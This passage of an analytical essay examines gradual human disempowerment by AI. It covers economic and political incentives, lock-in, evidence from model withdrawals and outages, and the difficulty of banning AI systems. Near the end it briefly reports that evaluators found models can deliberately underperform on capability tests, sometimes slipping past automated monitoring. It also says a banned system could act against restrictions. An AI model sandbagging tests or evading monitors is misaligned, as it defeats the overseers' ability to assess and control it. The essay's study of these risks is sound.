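2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems run on human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
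4. Where a system already rewards something that harms people, firms and governments can use AI to pursue the reward more effectively.
5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others more likely.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to secure food and shelter.

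The argument depends mostly on the influence people have without trying. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit summarises it by saying that economies and states suit human interests mostly because people are extremely useful to them. A hospital pays a nurse because it needs nursing, and other firms make things she wants because she has wages to spend. The state taxes those wages, and it needs officials to carry out its orders and soldiers to enforce them. The Russian monarchy fell in 1917 after troops sent to put down crowds in Petrograd joined them instead. A government with automated police would not run that risk, and could ignore protests that would have brought down an earlier one.

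Cultures have needed people too. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members were celibate, dwindled from several thousand in the nineteenth century to a handful today. Beliefs that harm the people who hold them tend to die out. Such beliefs might survive if machines did most of the work and produced most of what people read and watch.

Social media companies that sell advertising already have a harmful incentive, because they earn more when people scroll for longer than they meant to. Better AI would help them choose the material that keeps each person scrolling.

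### Why firms and governments would go along with it

Competition is the main pressure. If one insurer halves the cost of handling claims by using AI, a rival that insists on human staff will lose customers, whatever its managers would prefer.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a trap of this kind mathematically. Dismissed workers spend less, which reduces every firm's revenue, but the firm that dismisses them bears only part of the loss. Suppose there are ten identical firms, and each one that automates saves 4 million a year but cuts consumer spending by 10 million, spread evenly over all ten. A firm that automates alone saves 4 million and loses 1 million in sales, so it gains 3 million. If all ten automate, each saves 4 million but loses 10 million in sales, leaving it 6 million worse off. A firm that foresees this still has reason to automate, because holding back would spare it only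 1 million of the loss and forgo the 4 million saving.

This result assumes that new jobs or benefits do not replace the lost wages. A tax of more than 3 million on each firm that automated would also remove the incentive to automate. The model can therefore explain why dependence on AI might grow faster than anyone wanted, but not why the growth would be permanent.

People may also stop investing in human skills before AI can replace them. Suppose a course costs 100,000 and raises the student's pay by 10,000 a year. Over a 30-year career it returns 300,000, ignoring interest. A student who expects AI to take over the work in eight years would expect to get back only 80,000, so enrolling would look like a loss. If enough students decide not to enrol for this reason, employers will run short of skilled people and turn to AI sooner, even if the students' forecast was too early.

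Attempts to protect people from one system can leave them more exposed to another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, nobody would go hungry for lack of a job. But people who had depended on many employers would now depend on one state, and a bad government could do them more harm. AI companies could also spend some of their profits on lobbying to keep the tax low and on persuading the public that a low tax was fair.

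### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states because they depend on rents, which here means income from a resource such as oil. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) develops the comparison with AI most fully. A government that sells oil can prosper even if its people are unhealthy and badly educated. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies that get their income from AI would have similar incentives, with far more at stake. Oil states still need people to staff their ministries and armies, but a state with sufficiently capable AI might not.

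The evidence from oil states is mixed. The economist Paul Krugman calls the claim that resource-rich countries do worse in the long run "familiar though controversial". Most published studies of the political effects of resource wealth find that it does harm, but some credible ones find no effect, or an effect only in certain periods or places. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Countries that are already democracies might likewise keep their institutions if AI came to fund the state.

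Advocates sometimes overstate the comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments give citizens public jobs, healthcare and subsidies. Their citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in government. Kulveit and his co-authors fear something closer to this than to poverty.

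The same paper proposes a tax on the use of AI, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But the revenue would itself be a rent, so a state that came to rely on it might end up like an oil state.

Oil states also do not show that lost influence is permanent. In 2000, Mexican voters removed a party that had governed for 71 years, even though the government still drew much of its revenue from oil.

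### What would make the loss permanent

People can lose influence and later regain it, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits permanent disempowerment into two conditions. People must lose meaningful influence, and they must never again have a realistic way to restore it. The paper rates influence from 0 to 1 and considers the probability of permanent loss separately, so a low rating does not by itself imply that people could never recover.

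The usual explanation for why the loss of influence would be permanent is that people would no longer have the bargaining power to reverse it. Suppose a state taxes both wages and AI companies, and half the workers strike to demand that it withdraw AI. The state gives in only if the strike costs it more than withdrawal would.

| | Before automation | Partway | After automation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
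| Revenue from wages | 80 | 60 | 10 |
| Revenue from AI | 20 | 40 | 90 |
| Cost of the strike to the state | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| Cost of withdrawing AI | 20 | 40 | 90 |
| Does the state give in? | Yes | No | No |

Automation both weakens the strike and makes the demand more expensive to meet. In this example, the strike stops working once wages supply less than two-thirds of revenue, even though workers still pay for most of what the state does at that point. The exact threshold depends on invented figures and on the assumption that people returning to work would at first pay little tax. But workers in a real country could also lose this power well before they became unnecessary.

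Asbestos workers in the 1960s had often lost some of their health without knowing it, but they still had this leverage, although it worked slowly. Their employers still needed workers, so they could strike. They could also vote, and they could sue, as an insulation worker did in the American case of 1973.

AI that replaced workers would directly remove only their power to strike. They could still vote and sue, because those powers rest on law. The argument for irreversibility therefore also has to assume that legal rights weaken once nobody in power needs the people who hold them. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because they do little paid work but many democracies carefully protect their incomes. However, they live among taxpayers who expect to grow old themselves, so their position is weak evidence about a society that needed almost nobody's work.

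People have also regained bargaining power when they were needed again. After plague killed a third or more of England's population in 1348–49, landowners were short of labour, and Parliament tried to hold down wages but eventually failed. A shortage of AI might restore people's bargaining power in the same way, but firms can copy software cheaply, so a lasting shortage is hard to imagine.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives two other reasons why dependence on AI could be irreversible. In its scenario, automated systems run so much of the economy that shutting them down would cause immediate collapse, and any country that slowed automation would lose business to those that did not. Even a government that wanted to reverse course and had full public support would face both obstacles. Such a government could, however, withdraw AI in stages, negotiate with other countries and rebuild human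 capacity first. If people had lost their bargaining power, these preparations might never begin.

Lost bargaining power can explain why people could not force a reversal. But the loss would be permanent only if people were never needed again and nobody who still had power chose to help them. Kulveit and colleagues explain how human influence would decline in much more detail than why it could never recover.

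### Slow adoption and human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a very different future, in which more and more jobs consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity, which brought factories little extra productivity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy too. As machines took over some tasks, those tasks would become cheap, and people would move to others.

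Narayanan and Kapoor also think competition will often favour human control, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo has outlasted more aggressive rivals. They argue that when firms do compete by neglecting safety, regulation can stop them, as it did in meatpacking, mining and aviation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that harm from AI arises when organisations deploy it, which gives people many opportunities to intervene.

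*AI Is Not Normal Technology* responds that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike earlier ones. The argument of Kulveit and his co-authors also does not depend on speed. If people became less useful over 60 years instead of 15, they would have longer to respond, but their bargaining power would still fall. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that human work will become superfluous, but they say they cannot predict what follows the period they describe, so both sides could be right about different periods.

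They can also mean different things by control. An insurer may control its AI perfectly and use it to replace all its claims staff. Safety rules would make the AI reliable but wouldn't give the staff any more influence. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a person had to approve every action an AI system took, the approval would become a formality or a less safe competitor would win. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and competition between armies may be the hardest kind to regulate.

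### Owners, voters and honest advisers

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, accepts much of the mechanism but doubts that it would end human influence. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes, he points out that people would still own the companies, so if wages disappeared, all income would go to human owners. If AI systems earned money themselves, governments could tax more than half of it and give it to people. Davidson agrees that most people might lose their economic power, but says a small group of owners and officials would keep theirs. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power to well-aligned AI (AI that does what people want) is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

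Whether a few owners have kept their influence may matter little to people who have lost all of theirs, but it affects whether the loss can be reversed. The owners could decide to share power again, or they could quarrel and need allies. However, they might also defend their position, which could make the loss harder to reverse than in an economy with no one in charge.

Ownership is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on the state to enforce it. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, someone who lives on dividends and has no saleable skills cannot earn back what they lose. Formal power can also outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, though he has no say in how much they collect. But English kings knew they were losing power, because Parliament fought a civil war against one and drove out another. The example therefore gives little support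 to the idea that today's rulers would lose power without noticing.

Davidson expects honest AI to keep humans from being permanently disempowered. The leaders of a few countries and companies could ask their AI assistants where events were heading and get honest answers. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes a case where a warning would not be enough, because every firm can see the loss coming and automates anyway. Davidson replies that a few leaders who deal with one another repeatedly can cooperate, because each can punish cheating in the next round. His objection is therefore most persuasive if only a few companies and countries control advanced AI.

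Davidson also makes the strongest case he can for a future in which everyone loses power, though he still finds it more plausible that a few people would keep theirs. In this scenario, about 20 companies build leading systems and hundreds more adapt them. Honest AI is available, but most people come to prefer assistants that play down the danger, and they treat warnings as attacks on their status.

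People can also lose influence by trusting an adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a system that can only give advice. The system's influence grows as the user stops second-guessing it, and its answers affect how quickly that happens. A test before release might show that no single answer could do much harm, but still miss the influence the system would have a year later.

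Davidson's other reason for optimism is that people could deal with the problem as it emerged, when they would understand it better and have AI to help. This is a good reason not to settle every policy now. But if people lose bargaining power while they are learning, as in the tax example, they may understand the problem only when they can no longer do much about it.

### Whether people would resist

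Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario treats people as onlookers. Nearly all its feedback loops worsen the loss of influence, and few involve people noticing and fighting back. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely because he expects countries to diverge. The European Union, for example, might cushion job losses better than the United States.

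Jedlička's examples partly support the opposing argument. Machine-breaking did not stop mechanisation. American screenwriters striking in 2023 did win limits on the use of AI, but the studios still needed writers. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist. Jedlička thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives, which is when resistance would be most likely to work if this reasoning is correct.

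Resistance may not protect human influence, though. *What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed workers in four countries and grouped them by what they value in a job. Those with a "transactional" attitude to work were the most likely to expect AI to harm their country's political system, though only by 0.19 standard deviations above average. In Britain, they were also more in favour of dismantling existing political institutions than workers who valued the work itself. People angry about AI might weaken the parliaments and courts they would need to restrict it.

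### Evidence that would bear on the argument

No country has replaced most of its workers with AI, so current data cannot confirm the whole argument. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure disempowerment, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the concept still lacks a formal framework that defines it clearly.

The argument is easier to check one step at a time. If wages kept their share of national income and tax revenue while AI did more of the work, the need for people would not be disappearing, contrary to the prediction. If students and employers cut back on training for jobs that AI could not yet do, that would support the claim about skills. Researchers could also compare firms that keep people in charge of important decisions with competitors that do not. If the firms that keep people in charge held their market share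 without legal protection, competitive pressure would be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

Studies of individual users are less direct evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with chatbots, suggests one way that individual use could lead to a wider loss of human influence. Before AI replaces people altogether, people will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their human members let the AI shape their judgements, important work could stop reflecting human values even while humans were still nominally doing it. This hypothesis about how private habits might affect a whole economy cannot be tested with conversations alone.

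The premise that people's legal rights weaken once they are no longer useful may be testable in particular occupations. Narayanan and Kapoor report that copywriters and translators have already lost many jobs. If such groups could still win protection through courts and legislatures after employers no longer needed most of them, that would be evidence against the premise. That evidence would be weaker, however, if they won only because other voters still had jobs and feared losing them.

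## What happens when an AI system in use is withdrawn

Besides bargaining power, timing might prevent people from giving up AI, because they might discover the harm only after firms, schools and governments had arranged their work around it. Users have already lost several AI systems through bans, company decisions and breakdowns, and these cases give some idea of how much they depended on the systems.

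### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who taught technology policy at Aston University, described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, other things depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Lead in petrol was one of Collingridge's examples of an entrenched technology. Carmakers had designed engines for high-octane fuel, and refiners relied on lead to supply it, so removing the lead meant changing both the engines and the refining. Britain still used leaded petrol when he wrote, and stopped general sales about twenty years later. Entrenchment made withdrawal slower and more expensive but did not prevent it.

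No single AI model is likely to become entrenched, because developers replace their models every few months. But the habit of giving a task to AI can last much longer. A regulator might therefore find it easy to withdraw any particular model and still be unable to reverse the reliance on AI built up over many generations of models.

### Lock-in and its critics

Economists attribute part of the cost of late change to increasing returns, where a technology becomes more useful to each user as more people adopt it. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David applied this idea to the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. David thought that a rival layout, Dvorak, was faster. In 1989 W. Brian Arthur showed mathematically that small early advantages can decide which technology wins, even if it is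 the worse one. The result is lock-in, where leaving a technology costs more than staying with it, even if another would have been better from the start.

Suppose 100 insurers choose, one after another, whether to handle claims with an AI system or with human staff using better software. Each option improves as more insurers adopt it, because suppliers refine it and more workers learn to use it.

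| Insurers already using the option | Yearly value of the AI system | Yearly value of staff with better software |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 50 | 15 | 23 |
| 100 | 20 | 38 |

The first insurer picks AI because it would get 10 from AI and only 8 from staff. That makes AI slightly more valuable to the second, which also picks it, and so on. Once all 100 use AI, each gets 20. Each would be getting 38 if they had all chosen staff, but an insurer that switched on its own would get only 8. A phase-out date that applied to all of them would solve the problem by making them switch together.

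The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that harmful lock-in of this kind is rarer than David and Arthur suggest. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they pointed out that the best-known evidence for the Dvorak keyboard came from a US Navy test that its inventor had probably helped to run. A more careful test in 1956 found that retraining typists was not worth the cost.

They also argued that if an alternative is much better, somebody can make money by persuading people to switch. In the example, the first insurer to leave AI would lose 12 a year. Each departure makes AI less valuable and the alternative more valuable, until the two are equal after 30 departures. Paying each of those 30 insurers just enough to cover its first-year loss would cost about 186. Once every insurer had switched, they would together gain 1,800 a year. A company that owned the alternative could afford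 the payments and recover them later through its prices.

DuPont stood to profit from replacing CFCs, but no company owns the practice of having people handle claims. No company could therefore recover the cost of bringing that practice back, so a government would probably have to pay for it.

Disempowerment does not require lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis are right that a firm's continued use of a technology does not prove lock-in, because the firm may simply prefer it. But even if AI were the best choice for every insurer, individually and as a group, the public could gradually lose the influence that came from being needed.

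### Wide use and dependence

About 22 percent of American firms used AI in July 2026, up from 18 percent eight months earlier, according to the US Census Bureau. The bureau counts every firm equally, regardless of its size or how much it uses AI. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million by October 2025, according to OpenAI.

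These figures don't show how many users could stop. Almost every American driver used leaded petrol in 1970, but drivers could later do without it. A hospital may use its emergency generator for only a few hours a year but cannot safely do without it. Dependence is what people would lose if a system disappeared, including what they still could not replace after some time to adjust.

Dropping AI could cost a company money even if using it hasn't raised profits, so McKinsey's profit figure doesn't show that most companies could drop it at little cost. For example, if every insurer uses AI to cut costs and competition then forces them all to cut prices, none will see higher profits, but one that gave up AI would lose money. Some software developers already decline to work without AI, although that doesn't prove that they can't work without it.

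Better evidence comes from people who lost access to a system they were using. The several pauses in training new models in 2026 cannot provide it, because customers kept the models they already had.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's personal data on a huge scale to train the system. ChatGPT returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

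The ban was sudden and affected only Italy, so economists could compare Italian programmers with those elsewhere. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, logs the time of every public change. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used these records to study 8,193 users, 1,786 in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. They subtracted the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy, a method called difference-in-differences, so that anything affecting all three countries equally would cancel out.

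The main measure was releases, which are versions of a program ready for other people to install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4 percent published a release on an average day. In the first two working days of the ban, the Italian figure fell by about 1.2 percentage points relative to the other countries, or roughly half, and then recovered. The true fall could have been anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent. Broader measures of activity did not clearly change, and neither did releases by users who listed no organisation.

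Many Italians tried to get around the ban. On the first working day, searches for VPNs, services that can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Over the week, about 10% more people than expected used hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had published less because they were busy restoring their access.

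A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which came to a different conclusion. They added Spain, increased the number of users to over 36,000 and measured coding work more broadly rather than focusing on releases. They compared four working days before the ban with four after it. Overall output did not clearly change, although the share of users who closed an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day fell by about a third.

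Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did more without ChatGPT. In the first two working days they were about 10 percent more likely to produce something, and over the four days project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing them down. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. They add that ChatGPT may also have distracted these users.

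A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer loss. It followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. ChatGPT had helped novices' output most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short a period to judge the effect, because programmers work in cycles of design, coding and testing. That could explain why the earlier study did not detect a loss, but not why novices did better in the first days of the ban.

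All these figures are averages that include programmers who had never used ChatGPT, so regular users may have lost more. Programmers still had GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as they type. Kreitmeir and Raschky say Claude and Bard were available too, but Google did not offer Bard in the European Union until that July.

Most importantly, ChatGPT was still an early system when Italy banned it. It had been public for four months and could answer a question or write a short piece of code, but it could not carry out a whole project, as agents now can. Italian programmers managed fairly well without it for a month, but that is weak evidence about how they would manage without the systems of 2026. The regulator also acted while little depended on ChatGPT, when Collingridge would have expected a ban to cause little disruption.

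### Outages

Service failures provide more recent evidence. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 failures at 30 providers of AI and related computing services between January 2025 and October 2026. Wu then studied automated traders on Ethereum, a public ledger that records the programs traders install and the trades those programs make.

On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell to 67 percent of normal. Two days later it was 66 percent. The next day it seemed to rise above normal as delayed work appeared, although this could be due to chance. Over the four days, the number was about 15 percent below normal, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 31 percent. The same traders' releases of other software did not clearly fall, so a general slowdown probably doesn't explain the drop.

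Most trading programs that were already running carried on. Trades that exploit price differences between markets continued at 99 percent of their usual rate. The programs that make these trades act in milliseconds, so they cannot use a large AI model that takes several seconds to answer. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral were much rarer during failures. Wu could not explain the drop, but it did not consistently begin and end with the failures.

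Software that people write with AI can therefore keep working without it, at least for a while. A permanent withdrawal might do little damage on the first day but more later, as programs needed repairs and updates. Outages cannot show how much more, because a trader who expects the service back by evening can wait. People facing a permanent withdrawal would suffer longer but also have more reason to find another way to work.

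In customer support, people kept much of the benefit of AI after losing access to it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 workers, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised the number of problems its users solved per hour by 15 percent on average. When it broke down, workers who had been using it still outperformed those who never had, according to *The Economics of Generative AI*. They had apparently learned from its suggestions.

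This assistant was also an early one, and the people using it still did the job themselves, as the Italian programmers did. None of these studies covers a workplace where AI had replaced the staff. If the assistant had answered customers on its own and the employer had dismissed the support workers, nobody would have been left to answer customers when it failed.

### GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, a model known for its warm and flattering manner, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It restored the model to ChatGPT within 24 hours after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred the way GPT-4o talked.

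OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded. In January 2026 it gave two weeks' notice that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), though that could still be several hundred thousand people. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some users were planning protests outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described others trying to build their own versions.

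OpenAI softened the change for users who had built work around the old models. Software developers could still connect their own programs to GPT-4o, and OpenAI offers large organisations and universities some older models for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Techzine reports that OpenAI considered it practical to retire GPT-4o because of improvements in its replacements, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that GPT-5.1 was also retired from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

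The retirement of GPT-4o shows that a company can withdraw a model that some users are attached to if it gives notice and offers a replacement. But the replacement was another OpenAI model, so users who accepted it were as dependent on AI as before.

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 much faster. On 12 June 2026, the US government, citing national security, ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

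The suspension of Fable 5 showed that a government can almost immediately shut down a model that runs on a company's own computers. No government could have removed the asbestos already in buildings or the CFCs already in the air so quickly. But the suspension could not show how well people would manage without AI. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only three days before the US government's order, so few customers can have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that its other models would stay available.

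### What could replace AI

Refiners that stopped adding lead to gasoline could raise octane in other ways. A firm that stopped using AI would also need another way to do the work, and its options would depend on the task.

People are the most obvious substitute, since they did much of this work until recently. They usually cost more, and a firm that has dismissed its staff could not switch back quickly. AI also does things that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as translating every customer review on a website into twenty languages. Without AI, firms would realistically do less of that work.

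Older software can do tasks that follow fixed rules, such as calculating tax or finding documents that contain a particular phrase. It is cheap, and its behaviour is easier to predict than an AI system's. But it does poorly at work that depends on understanding ordinary language, such as deciding whether a customer's description of a burst pipe fits the terms of an insurance policy.

A narrower AI system might handle the insurance claim and nothing else. Such systems are easier to test, and a regulator could withdraw one without disturbing the others. Kreitmeir and Raschky favour more specialised tools, such as Copilot, over general chatbots because they expect that clearer limits on a tool's output would prevent some errors. A narrower system could also reduce epistemic erosion, since a program that only assesses burst pipes has little effect on what people believe about politics. It would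 not necessarily reduce disempowerment, because it could replace claims staff as completely as a general system could.

The easiest replacement for a withdrawn AI system is usually another provider's model, but the user then still depends on AI. Suppose an insurer replaces its 200 claims handlers with one company's AI, and a regulator then withdraws that system. The insurer signs a contract with a second company and is soon processing claims again, but it still has no staff who can do the work. Similarly, a refrigerator maker that changed its CFC supplier would still have been using chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

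Changing provider helps when only one system is faulty or too expensive, but the change may take time. Wu found that releases of new trading programs fell during OpenAI's outages, even though rival companies' models were usually working.

Rival providers may also fail together. Among the disruptions in Wu's register that affected software developers and had a stated cause, 27 percent began with a cloud computing service the AI company relied on, and two AI companies may rent computers from the same service. Another 19 percent came from too much demand, which a withdrawal could make worse. If three equal providers each ran at 80 percent of capacity and one shut down, the other two would each need to run at 120 percent to serve everyone. The 27 and 19 percent figures are uncertain because 95 percent of the companies' status reports gave no cause.

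Competition between providers could make AI as a whole harder to withdraw. An insurer that has contracts with two AI companies has less reason to keep trained staff in reserve, because it expects one system to cover for the other. Although the second contract would better protect the insurer if one system were withdrawn, it would leave the insurer less prepared to lose both.

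## Banning a substance and banning a system that adapts

To stop insurers from moving to another AI provider, a government would have to ban a whole class of systems at once. The Montreal Protocol did this for CFCs. Unlike CFCs, an AI system might resist a ban, and so might the people who build and use it.

Both makers and users of CFCs adapted to the ban. Most makers moved to substitutes such as HFCs, and some factories later made CFC-11 in secret. American garages bought smuggled CFC-12 for older cars in the 1990s. These responses reduced the benefits of the ban but did not defeat it.

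AI developers could adapt faster than chemical firms. DuPont had to find new compounds, test whether they were poisonous and build factories to make them, whereas a developer can release an altered model within weeks. Users can react within hours, as many Italians did when their regulator blocked ChatGPT. Unlike the chemicals, a banned system could itself act against the restriction.

### Deciding what to ban

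CFC-12 has the formula CCl₂F₂. A customs laboratory can test a cylinder for it, and a positive result means the same today as it did in 1987. A manufacturer can avoid the ban only by making a different compound, which regulators can then add to the list of banned substances.

Unlike a chemical, AI has no formula that separates it from other software. A ban would have to target something that tends to accompany the harm, such as the amount of computation used to train a system, what the system can do, or what people use it for.

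Training compute is the easiest of these to count. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its developer extra duties. A ban could draw the same kind of line, but figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, show how quickly such a line goes out of date. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one capability score:

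| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (operations) | Capability score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 50 × 10²⁵ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 0.58 × 10²⁵ | 148 |

A ban on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would cover GPT-4 but miss Kimi K2.5, a much more capable model that the Chinese company Moonshot trained with about a quarter of GPT-4's compute. Grok 4 scored about the same as Kimi K2.5 but used roughly 86 times as much compute. Epoch calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but even if the estimate is ten times too high, Grok 4 still used more than eight times as much as Kimi K2.5. Regulators could lower the threshold every year or so, but the ban would then cover more and more developers, including small ones, and many older models that do little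 harm.

A limit on capability would be tied more closely to the harm. But what a model can do depends partly on the software around it, which gives it instructions and lets it use other programs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, spent two weeks improving this software for one model, and the model's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best version also solved a quarter of the tasks with about 13 percent of the text processing that an unimproved version needed. A model could therefore pass a regulator's test in March and exceed the limit in May without being retrained.

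Tests can also miss capabilities when a model underperforms. AISI found that models can do this when instructed to, sometimes subtly enough to escape automated monitoring. It had not detected any model deliberately underperforming without such an instruction. Even with a perfect test, regulators would have more companies to oversee over time, because the cost of building a system with any given capability has fallen quickly. If only three companies could build a system that exceeds a limit this year, thirty might be able to a few years later.

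A government could instead ban a use, for example by forbidding insurers to let AI decide claims. A rule like this does not depend on how developers train their models. It was fairly easy to enforce when insurers needed a specialised product to decide claims by machine, because inspectors could look for the product. Now a claims handler can paste the papers into a general assistant and sign its answer, and the file will show a decision by a person. As general systems improve, they can serve more banned uses without anyone selling them for the purpose.

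Regulators could combine the measures, using compute to identify developers, tests to identify dangerous models, and rules on use for everyone else. They would have to revise all three often because AI systems keep changing. Even for asbestos, which doesn't change, the EPA took 35 years to replace its failed ban.

### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could suspend Claude Fable 5 at once because the model ran on computers under the company's control. No company has that control over an open-weight model, because its parameters (the numbers set during training) are public. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes a model's parameters can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. People can keep copies on private machines, pass them on, and undo the training that makes the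 model refuse harmful requests.

Some users want open models for the same reason. AISI counts it as a benefit that a provider cannot alter or discontinue an open model people have come to rely on, which GPT-4o's admirers would have liked. Open models also let a hospital keep its patients' data on its own computers, and some safety research requires access to the parameters. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against an attack by AI agents in July 2026. A ban on publishing parameters would therefore sacrifice some of these benefits, and it would not affect the copies people already have.

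How much a ban on closed models could achieve depends on how far open models lag behind them. Epoch AI put the average lag in general capability at four months in May 2026. In July, AISI found that the best open models matched the cybersecurity skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 figure of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

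The true lags may be longer than these estimates. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. The open models that AISI tested also matched closed models from before April 2026, when two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity skill that AISI had ever seen. AISI does not claim that open models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

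Suppose closed models first acquire a harmful ability in January, and governments take two years to agree on a ban, as they did after the discovery of the ozone hole with the Montreal Protocol. If open models lag closed ones by seven months, anyone could have downloaded one with the same ability since August of the first year. Even with a lag of 14 months, the ban would come ten months too late. Governments could avoid this by restricting publication before settling everything else, but they have been slow to cover open models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cybersecurity risks of new models seems to leave them out.

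Copies of an AI model on private disks resemble the CFCs still held in old foam. However, a stored model does nothing until somebody runs it, while the foam leaks on its own. People can also copy the model as often as they like, but the gas in the foam eventually runs out.

A few surviving copies of a banned model matter a great deal for cyberattacks, which one person could carry out, but much less for disempowerment, which requires most employers and governments to replace people. An insurer that secretly used the model to process a million claims a year would have large computing bills, hardly any claims staff, and employees who might report it. Inspectors could find that insurer even if they could never find every copy. Epistemic erosion falls between the two, because a small group with an open model could publish huge numbers of false articles but would still need people to read and believe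 them.

### What AI systems have done on their own

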